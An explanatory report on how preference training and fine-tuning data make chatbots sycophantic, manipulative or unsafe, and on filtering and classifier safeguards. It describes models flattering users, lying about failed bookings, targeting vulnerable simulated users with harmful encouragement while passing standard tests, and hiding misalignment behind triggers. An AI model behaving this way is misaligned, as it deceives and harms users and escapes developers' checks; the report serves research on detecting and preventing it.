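Users can also influence a chatbot after a conversation ends, because developers train later versions on ratings of its replies. Some ratings come from paid workers who compare two replies, and others from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, this training can produce a chatbot that agrees most of the time, even if none of the rated replies contains an offensive word. Researchers call this sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

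### How training amplifies a slight preference

The second model that scores answers in post-training, known as a reward model, learns from these ratings. Developers adjust the chatbot toward replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximize as

average reward − (1/β) · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

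KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones, and β sets how hard training pushes for reward. If training worked perfectly, the new probability of each reply would be proportional to

(starting probability) · exp(β · reward)

In an invented example, a user says something false, and the chatbot can either agree or politely correct the mistake. The starting model agrees 20% of the time. Raters comparing the two replies choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. From these choices, a standard reward model gives the agreeing reply a reward that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The table shows how often the trained chatbot would agree, both with these ratings and if raters instead chose the correction 55% of the time.

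| Training pressure (β) | 55% of raters choose agreement | 55% of raters choose correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.4% |

A nearly even split among raters can therefore produce a chatbot that almost always agrees, or one that almost never does. Real training only approximates the formula, but Shapira and colleagues found that it predicts the direction of the change. They collected messages in which users expressed false beliefs, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the messages. For those messages, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. For the rest, it made agreement less common.

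### Whether raters prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. For example, when a user questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. To see whether ratings might contribute to sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and calculated which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies. Training with the reward model for Claude 2 made some kinds of sycophancy more common, but some kinds were already present before that training.

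This study did not separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three collections of human ratings. HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues also used, comes from paid workers. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment sampled people in five countries to capture a range of values. The gap for each collection is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

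| Ratings | More agreeable reply preferred | Less agreeable reply preferred | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. This counts against the explanation that people just like flattery. The results also suggest that the choice of raters and their instructions matter a lot, since Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the opposite.

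But even a weak preference can be harmful. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, compared with 55% in the invented example. In many of those wins the agreement was deserved, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the ratings, so these figures don't measure a chatbot's level of sycophancy.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In the same paper, a model wrote scoring instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. Its instructions for supportiveness penalized replies that "challenge the user's position", although the researchers had not mentioned sycophancy. They then trained some copies of a small Llama model with the instructions for these values and others with instructions favoring the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first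 group and 36.9% in the second. The difference was modest, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

### When models learn to give in

Models learn some sycophancy in pretraining, before anyone rates their answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with seven or eight billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. When a multiple-choice question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model (one that has only been pretrained) shifted toward B. Base models also gave a professor's claim more weight than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. It's hard to see how a toxicity filter could prevent models from learning to defer to such claims.

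Giving in to an objection is different. After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. The released chatbots typically dropped more than half of their least firmly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. In the Tülu 3 family of models, this tendency was strongest after training on example dialogues, and preference training reduced it.

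In another model family, preference training had the opposite effect. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, challenged correct answers from OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterward. No person had rated the replies used in that training. For about half of the training pairs, the developers had treated a large model's reply as better than a small model's.

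The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged, and OLMo seems to have picked up this difference along with the large model's better writing. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Tülu 3's original preference training had slightly lowered its rate, but the rate more than doubled when they retrained it on pairs from the same two models. Preference training can therefore cause or reduce sycophancy, depending on how the preferred replies differ from the rejected ones.

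### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The company noticed the problem by Sunday and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

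In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

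Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is unusually direct evidence, because OpenAI could see every change it had made and the problem was serious enough for it to undo them. But OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed only the new reward. The update also included fresher data, so the rewards may not have been the only cause.

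OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested a similar feature in 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message. Inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The profiles described invented users, so the increase in real products could be larger or smaller. Still, personalization can make a chatbot more sycophantic without further training.

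### Learning which users to manipulate

A chatbot trained on ratings from its own users can learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through ordinary safety training and at first behaved well in most of their tests. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated therapy clients to use drugs or act violently if they wanted to hear that. When a booking tool failed, it told customers their booking had gone through, because admitting the error earned bad ratings.

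The researchers then set up the training so that only 2% of the therapy clients rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these clients from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and on RealToxicityPrompts were about the same as before training, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

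Another model played the users and produced all of these ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. The descriptions in the main experiment also made susceptible clients easy to identify by calling them gullible or overdependent, although the researchers report that the result held without such explicit labels.

Newer evidence from real users supports part of the concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. At least in the short term, users tended to rate conversations favorably when the chatbot might have undermined their judgment. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better replies. The study did not train a model on the ratings, so it shows that the incentive may exist but does not show that Claude learned from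 it.

### Sexual advances from a companion chatbot

Average ratings are a particularly poor guide to how affectionate a chatbot should be, because the same message can please one person and upset another. Suppose a companion chatbot sends a flirtatious message to 1,000 users. If 300 click thumbs-up, 50 click thumbs-down and the rest don't respond, 86% of the ratings are positive. Training on those ratings could make the chatbot flirt more, even though one user in 20 disliked the message enough to click thumbs-down.

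Some users of Replika, a companion app made by Luka, have complained that its chatbot sexually harassed them. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of the app posted on the Google Play Store between 2017 and 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept 35,105 that a program classified as negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment, and people checked them and confirmed 800.

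Two researchers developed categories for the complaints, and a review could belong to more than one. In 22.1% of the 800 reviews, users described persistent advances that continued after they objected. Another 13.2% described unwanted photo exchanges, in which the chatbot sent sexual pictures or asked users for photos, and 11.6% said that romantic or sexual messages led to an offer of a paid subscription. In 10.6%, safety features had failed. Some users had repeatedly voted down the advances or told the chatbot to stop. One had set it to act as a brother, but it still flirted. About 40% of the reviews gave too little detail to classify further.

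Namvarpour and colleagues suggest several causes of Replika's unwanted intimacy, including flawed training data, poor design, a business model that used intimacy to sell subscriptions, and user feedback. Luka's chief executive said in 2021 that Replika ran on a version of GPT-2 adjusted using such feedback. Earlier research found that its main users were young men, a group more likely to start offensive conversations, so their ratings could have made the chatbot a poor fit for other people.

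The timing of the complaints is some evidence that product design was a cause. Complaints increased around September 2022, when Replika's characters were first able to send selfies. They peaked at just under 3% of the month's reviews in December, when Replika's maker, Luka, extended erotic selfies to male characters. They fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual role-play in early 2023. The restriction followed hostile press coverage and an order from Italy's data protection authority that barred Luka from using Italians' personal data.

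Reviews cannot show whether data, rewards, product design or paid features caused the advances. A reviewer sees the message but not why the system sent it, and several of these possible causes changed around the same time. Press coverage may also have prompted more people to complain. Luka could have tested the causes separately, for example by turning off the selfies or the subscription offers for a random group of users without changing the model. Reviews also cannot show how common the advances were, because most users never write one.

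### When company rules permit the behavior

In August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's internal guidelines for staff and contractors on acceptable chatbot behavior. The guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

A written rule affects what the later stages of development can correct. A reviewer who followed Meta's rule would have approved a romantic reply to a child, and the reply would have passed a safety test based on that rule. Filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data would not have changed either result. The rule alone doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations, or that it caused any particular one.

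### Ratings are training data too

A supporter of filtering could reasonably object that ratings and role-play logs are also training data, so developers should filter them too. Such filtering sometimes works. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often reduced the harm. Deleting sexual role-play logs would probably also make a companion chatbot less likely to proposition people.

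But the filter has to detect the behavior that the ratings reward, which may not be visible in the words. In the booking experiment, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk customers out of booking. One reply asked whether the customer really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the filter let replies like this through because they looked harmless. In the therapy conversations, adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data.

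OLMo 3 is harder to explain because its preference data contained no obvious examples of sycophancy. Among about 260,000 training pairs, Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the model did not abandon a correct answer in any of them. The data even appeared to discourage sycophancy, since when only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false assumption, that reply was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

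To find pairs that might encourage sycophancy less obviously, the researchers next measured how OLMo's internal activity had changed during preference training, then searched for pairs whose preferred and rejected replies differed in a similar way. Removing the 60,000 closest matches barely reduced sycophancy, although in earlier research, removing 30,000 pairs by the same method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full effect on sycophancy. Changing which models wrote the preferred and rejected replies did reduce it.

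In the invented example with the 55% preference, deleting offensive replies would change nothing, because both replies are polite. Deleting every comparison between agreement and correction would remove the preference for agreement, but it would also discard the choices of the 45% who preferred the correction. A developer could instead ask people who have checked the facts to rate the replies again.

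Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for agreeing with a false belief by just enough to cancel the raters' bias. In the example, that means subtracting about 0.2, and the chatbot would then agree 20% of the time no matter how strongly it was trained to maximize the reward. They derived this correction mathematically but did not train a chatbot with it. The correction requires a program that can recognize both agreement and falsehood, and a chatbot trained against that program might learn to agree in ways the program doesn't detect.

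## Can training data that looks harmless teach harmful behavior?

The preference data that made OLMo 3 sycophantic contained almost no visible sycophancy. Training data that looks harmless can also weaken a chatbot's refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained chatbots further on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular sets of everyday instructions and answers. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Follow the Gradient* that this weakened the chatbots' safeguards, although nobody had put anything malicious in the data.

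Training data that looks harmless can make a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *DataShield* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on plainly harmful requests. It complied with 11% of them at first and 62% after further training on 10,000 Alpaca examples. Filters for offensive content let most such data through. Filters that estimate what a model will learn from the data work better, but often leave much of the damage in place.

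### How a harmless example can weaken a refusal

Each training example changes a model's weights in the direction that most reduces its error on that example. The gradient describes this direction, and the same change also makes other replies more or less likely. If g(x) is the gradient for a training example x and g(h) is the gradient for a harmful reply h, one small training step on x changes the penalty for h (the −log p of the likelihood objective) by about

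−η · g(x) · g(h)

where η is the size of the step. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the penalty falls and the harmful reply becomes more likely.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient for a harmful reply is (2, 2). The answer to an arithmetic problem has the gradient (3, 1), so the dot product of the two gradients is 8. With a step size of 0.01, training on that answer lowers the penalty on the harmful reply by 0.08, which makes the reply about 8% more likely. Another harmless answer has the gradient (1, −2), so the dot product is −2 and training on it makes the harmful reply about 2% less likely. A filter that examines the text of the two answers cannot determine which one makes the harmful reply more likely.

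In both helpful and harmful answers, the assistant does what the user asked. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues looked for this shared compliance in the internal activations of Llama 3 8B. They compared activations for answers that complied with harmful requests with those for refusals, and used the difference as a "compliance" direction. After benign fine-tuning, harmful requests moved the model's activations much further along this direction. The model's internal response to harmfulness barely changed, and harmful requests remained easy to separate from harmless ones. The model apparently still detects harmful requests but has become more likely to answer them.

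The damage seems to come mostly from a minority of examples. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of safe ones. Training on these examples raised a model's attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% after training on 100 random ones. The selected examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and math questions. If a minority of examples is responsible, a developer could in principle delete them.

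### Finding the examples by their effect

Reddy and colleagues made this kind of search practical for a full post-training dataset. In about an hour on eight high-end processors, they computed a compressed gradient for each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open collection of instructions and answers. They compared these with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, deleted the 20% of Tulu 3 that matched most closely, and trained models on the rest.

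For comparison, they also deleted a random 20% of the data and, in separate runs, the 20% that a language model judged least safe. They then attacked the trained models with an automated method that appends optimized text to a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judged least safe 20% removed | Closest 20% by gradient removed |
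|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Selecting data by content hardly helped the three small models. It lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, but only by about one point more than random deletion. Selecting by gradient worked best for all four models, and their scores on tests of general ability changed little. A model with 0.6 billion parameters computed the gradients, so a developer can use a much smaller model to select data for a large one.

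The improvement was smaller against a second attack, which starts with innocent questions and leads up to a harmful one over several turns. Its success rate fell by three to seven percentage points and was still between 36% and 43%.

Deleting more data eventually raised the attack success rate. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate was 38.0% with unfiltered data. The content judge's best result was 35.0%, after it removed 10% of the data, but removing 40% raised the rate to 43.0%. Selection by gradient also stopped helping beyond 20%, and at 40% the rate was back up to 39.0%. This may be because both methods delete refusals. Even at 20%, each removed about a third or more of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that contains refusals of harmful requests.

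The gradient method flagged an odd collection of examples. In one set of math problems, the deleted examples were 1.7 times as likely as the others to contain a Python error message. The method also tended to delete word problems solved in a few quick sums and keep problems that required algebra or calculus. Other deletions included requests to write a simple Python function and a greeting answered with "Hello! How can I assist you today?"

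Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of complying immediately. They call these patterns suggestive because they did not remove each kind of example separately and retrain. A developer could test the idea by removing only the examples with error messages, retraining, and measuring whether attacks succeed less often.

### Narrow flaws that spread

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples can also cause broad harmful behavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code and not warn the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

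A toxicity filter would let this data through, because a line of code that allows every user of a computer to change a file contains no insults. But the code can still do harm, and a program that scans for security flaws could catch some of it.

A model could learn to write bad code but otherwise behave well. Soligo and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that models can learn this narrow behavior if an added KL penalty discourages wider changes. Without that penalty, training favors general misalignment, which fits the training data better and is less affected by small disturbances.

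Training data may not need to be flawed to cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. Further training may partly overwrite a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain. Measured rates of misalignment also vary a lot with the model and the training setup (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

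Gradients can connect insecure code to the behavior it causes, but perhaps too late to help a developer screen data. Reddy and colleagues compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 matched secure ones. In a Mistral model that had already become misaligned, a random insecure example was closer, measured by gradients, to the model's own harmful answers than a random secure one 86.5% of the time (chance is 50%). In a misaligned Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%. Before any training on insecure code, when a developer would have to decide whether to use the data, the figures were 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen, so the connection was weak or absent.

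### When good data hides the problem

A developer who can't find every flawed example might try to offset them by adding many good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Conditional misalignment* by mixing the insecure code with helpful conversations. They asked the trained models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had another model judge the answers.

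After training on a mixture of insecure code and other data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. Its rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the training data. With that prompt and only 20% insecure code, the rate was still 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained in a mixture with 5% insecure code.

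The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. In a second experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but gave none when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

Training on good examples after the bad ones worked much better than mixing them. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, still about ten times its rate without the instruction. An unmodified GPT-4o had a rate of zero.

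The researchers also studied inoculation prompting. While GPT-4.1 was being trained on insecure code, a system prompt told it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Because the bad code then fits the instruction, training is less likely to change the model's ordinary character. This suppressed misalignment in normal use, but harmless-looking system prompts could bring it back. One of the most effective closely resembled the lines about political correctness that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. The same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1. This shows how an instruction that is safe for one model can be unsafe for another, though it isn't evidence that Grok's training data had a similar flaw.

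Supporters of filtering can also cite these results. Dubiński and colleagues added good data but left in the bad data, which a filter would remove. If dilution only hides a problem, finding and deleting the flawed examples becomes more important. It also becomes harder, because a filter that misses a few percent of them may leave a model that passes ordinary safety tests but misbehaves in the situations the missed examples came from.

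### A tendency that survived the filter

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) found that deleting every harmful action from a dataset made almost no difference. The dataset consisted of about 1,000 invented records of an AI agent at work, each showing a task, the software tools the agent used, and the results, without any written reasoning.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the records under instructions to make the agent run into an obstacle and remove it, for example by shutting down another program. In one record, an agent analyzing students' coursework notices that a program for monitoring campus printers is using a lot of computing power, lowers that program's priority, and finishes the analysis.

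Dixit then had Gemini delete the harmful steps, the borderline ones and any mention of their results. In the coursework record, this cut the agent's actions from eight to five, all of them ordinary. For comparison, Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote new records for the same tasks without being told to include harmful actions. A public dataset called ToolACE was another control.

Dixit trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset and ran each copy 1,000 times through a test scenario in which an agent has the chance to leak confidential information.

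| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records, harmful actions deleted | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude | 11.0% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |

Training on the original records raised leaking by about 20 percentage points, and filtering the records reduced that increase by only 0.3 points. Gemini-written records that were harmless from the start still raised leaking by 11 points. So roughly half of the increase came with any Gemini-written records of this kind, and most of the rest came from something the harmful instructions had left in the data that the filter missed.

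Dixit calls this a form of phantom transfer, in which a tendency passes from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it. In earlier work that Dixit describes, Draganov and colleagues found that a model told to hold a certain attitude could pass it on through ordinary instructions and answers. The transfer worked between different families of models, and it still occurred after the whole dataset was reworded.

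Dixit could not explain what carried the tendency. It might be the wording, such as the names of tools and the details the agent typed in, or the structure, such as the order of the agent's actions. The tool names looked ordinary, and a language model that checked them found nothing suspicious. The filtered records also used a noticeably different mix of tools from the originals, which makes it harder to explain why the two had the same effect. Dixit proposes replacing the names with random synonyms. If the tendency disappeared, the wording would be responsible.

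Another, more ordinary explanation is that visible traces of the deleted steps may have remained in the records. The filter did not change each record's opening message, which listed the tools available to the agent. That list could still include tools for monitoring other programs, even when the remaining steps never used them.

The effect was also narrow. Blackmail rates in a related scenario stayed below 3% for every model, and none schemed against its developers in other tests. Scores on general safety tests, including one for toxic language, fell by similar amounts whichever records a model had trained on, so the difference would not have shown up in those tests. Dixit used one model and only one version of each main scenario, though leaking rates can change a lot with the wording of a prompt.

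Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Filtering by predicted effect

The best reply on behalf of filtering is that developers have been filtering for the wrong thing. DataShield, the method that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose, scores each example by how far it would push a model toward compliance:

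score = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

Here h is the average internal activation over an answer, and v is the compliance direction. A high score means the training answer is more compliant than the one the model would have written. To save time, the researchers estimated the second term from the last token of the request.

They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples from samples of 10,000. The table shows how often two Llama models complied with plainly harmful requests.

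| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | All examples | Highest-scoring 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |

The filter removed most of the damage in the mildest case. In the others, the models remained far less safe than before fine-tuning.

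Stricter selection did much better. When the researchers trained Llama 3 on only the 1,000 Dolly examples with the lowest scores, it complied with 2% of the harmful requests, fewer than before fine-tuning. With 1,000 random examples, it complied with 37%. With the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that judges content, rated safest, it complied with 67%, so selecting by content was worse than choosing at random on this dataset. On Alpaca, however, Llama Guard's safest examples did better than a random selection.

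DataShield mostly flagged long answers to open-ended questions, and rated classification and fact-finding tasks as low risk. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, found short, direct answers suspicious. The two methods used different datasets, models and scores, and either pattern may not hold for other data. A few of the flagged examples were also not entirely harmless, including one that explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a light bulb to get out of school.

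Chen and colleagues try to predict which failures will appear after training, without access to the model's internal numbers. A language model reads samples of a dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly they encourage bad behavior. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often each kind of failure usually appears and how prone the model already is to it. The researchers tested the system on pairs of cases, one in which a failure appeared after training and one in which it did not. It gave the first a higher risk about 80% of the time, compared with at most 65% for leading models asked directly for a forecast.

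The researchers used these forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and deleted 244. All 1,000 had already passed the commercial filter that OpenAI applies to fine-tuning data. The table shows how many percentage points training added to the rate of bad answers on multiple-choice questions, averaged over 15 kinds of failure.

| Model | All 1,000 conversations | 244 removed by forecast | 244 removed at random |
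|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

So the commercial filter had let through conversations that made at least one model slightly worse, and the forecasts helped find them. But the differences are small, and for GPT-4.1 random deletion worked better. Another model rated how concerning the behavior was, from 1 to 10, in 1,500 simulated conversations with each version of GPT-4.1. The version trained on all the data averaged 2.95 and the filtered version 2.91, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

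Forecasts helped more when the data contained more bad examples. After the researchers replaced a tenth of the conversations with flattering business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron. Some bad examples were still hard to detect in another test, where the dataset included coding answers that were deliberately worse than the model could have written. An ordinary classifier found 2% of these answers, and a classifier given the forecasts found 21%.

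### What a filter would have to look for

These results are evidence against filtering by visible content more than against filtering itself. Both Reddy and colleagues and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues filtered out training examples, and the models became safer. Chen and colleagues worked from the same text that a content filter checks, but asked what a model would learn from it instead of whether it was offensive.

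That question is harder to answer, partly because the answer depends on the model. When Reddy and colleagues used a misaligned Qwen model to compare code examples with harmful answers from Mistral, the secure examples scored higher than the insecure ones about three quarters of the time. For a filter to work, the insecure examples would have to score higher. The developer also has to decide in advance which behavior to look for. Reddy and colleagues searched for examples that resemble unsafe answers and did not test whether their method finds examples that teach flattery.

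Either kind of filter also depends on the problem being in particular examples. If a tendency is spread across a whole dataset, as Dixit suspects, deleting the worst fifth would leave most of it. The developer would have to replace the data or change how it is produced. In Dixit's experiment, asking Gemini for harmless records from the start cut the increase in leaking by about half, and asking Claude for them cut it by about two thirds.

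## At which stage do safeguards work best?

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook tested safeguards at several stages on one family of chatbots. They filtered the pretraining data, replaced unsafe training replies, blocked words during decoding and added a separate classifier. Of these, the classifier worked best in hostile conversations. Developers now combine several of these methods, and classifiers have become much cheaper to run. Classifiers work best on narrow subjects such as weapons, and less well on replies whose harm is a matter of judgment.

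### One family of chatbots, several safeguards

The main chatbot had 2.7 billion parameters. It learned from 1.5 billion Reddit exchanges and then from a smaller set of polite conversations. The researchers made a hard test by paying people to goad chatbots into offensive replies. They set aside 180 of these conversations, had each version of the chatbot write the next reply, and asked three people to judge each reply.

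| Safeguard | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Unsafe training replies replaced with a change of subject | 75.6% |
| Separate classifier | 87.2% |
| Separate classifier, also trained on provoking conversations | 94.4% |
| The same, plus a classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

The separate classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft. If it flags either, the system discards the draft and suggests a random topic. When a user called old people gross, the plain chatbot agreed, while the version with the best safety classifier asked whether the user would like to talk about the musician Gary Numan.

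A system that always changed the subject would score very well on this test, so Xu and colleagues also looked at ordinary chats. In these, the classifier trained on provoking conversations changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, and people found the chatbot about as engaging as before. The last two rows of the table differ by only four replies.

In the approach shown in the second row, the researchers tried to build the classifier's decisions into the model. Wherever the classifier flagged a training message or its reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. The finished chatbot then needed no separate classifier, but this achieved just under two thirds of the improvement from running the same classifier during the chat.

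Blocking words during decoding barely helped. On ordinary Reddit threads, an automated classifier flagged 10.0% of the plain chatbot's replies. Banning the words on one list lowered this to 9.1%, and banning those on another lowered it to 7.9%. The chatbot could still write offensive replies using only permitted words.

Xu and colleagues tested data filtering on smaller models, with 400 million parameters. One filter deleted a training example if its classifier flagged either the message or the reply, and kept 70% of the data. The other deleted everything by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, and kept only 30%. The table shows how often the automated classifier flagged the models' replies to Reddit threads.

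| Pretraining data | After pretraining | After further training on polite conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 15.9% | not reported |
| Filtered by author | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Filtered by post | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Unsafe replies replaced or deleted | 0.05% | 13.2% |

Filtering by author deleted much more data but worked less well, probably because many people who are usually polite occasionally write something toxic. After training on the polite conversations, the two filters worked about equally well. Without an unfiltered model for comparison at that point, it's impossible to tell how much either filter still helped.

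The last row shows that testing too early can mislead. The model with replaced replies was almost never offensive after pretraining, partly because it changed the subject too often. Further training on polite conversations made it the most offensive of the three. When the researchers added enough changes of subject to that training, its rate of offensive replies fell to 0.2%. Developers therefore have to retest a safeguard after every later stage of training.

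These filtering results come from smaller models, milder conversations and an automated judge, so they shouldn't be ranked against the 87.2% and 94.4%. The study shows that a good classifier can prevent most bad replies to hostile users, but not how a chatbot trained on filtered data would have done on the same 180 conversations.

### Hostile users and long chats

Xu and colleagues did not expect filtering to be enough when users are hostile. They argue that a model trained only on clean text won't have learned how to answer a hostile message, and that chatbots tend to copy or agree with what users write. Hostile messages are also common. Earlier research they cite suggests that one conversation in ten may contain unprovoked abuse of the chatbot.

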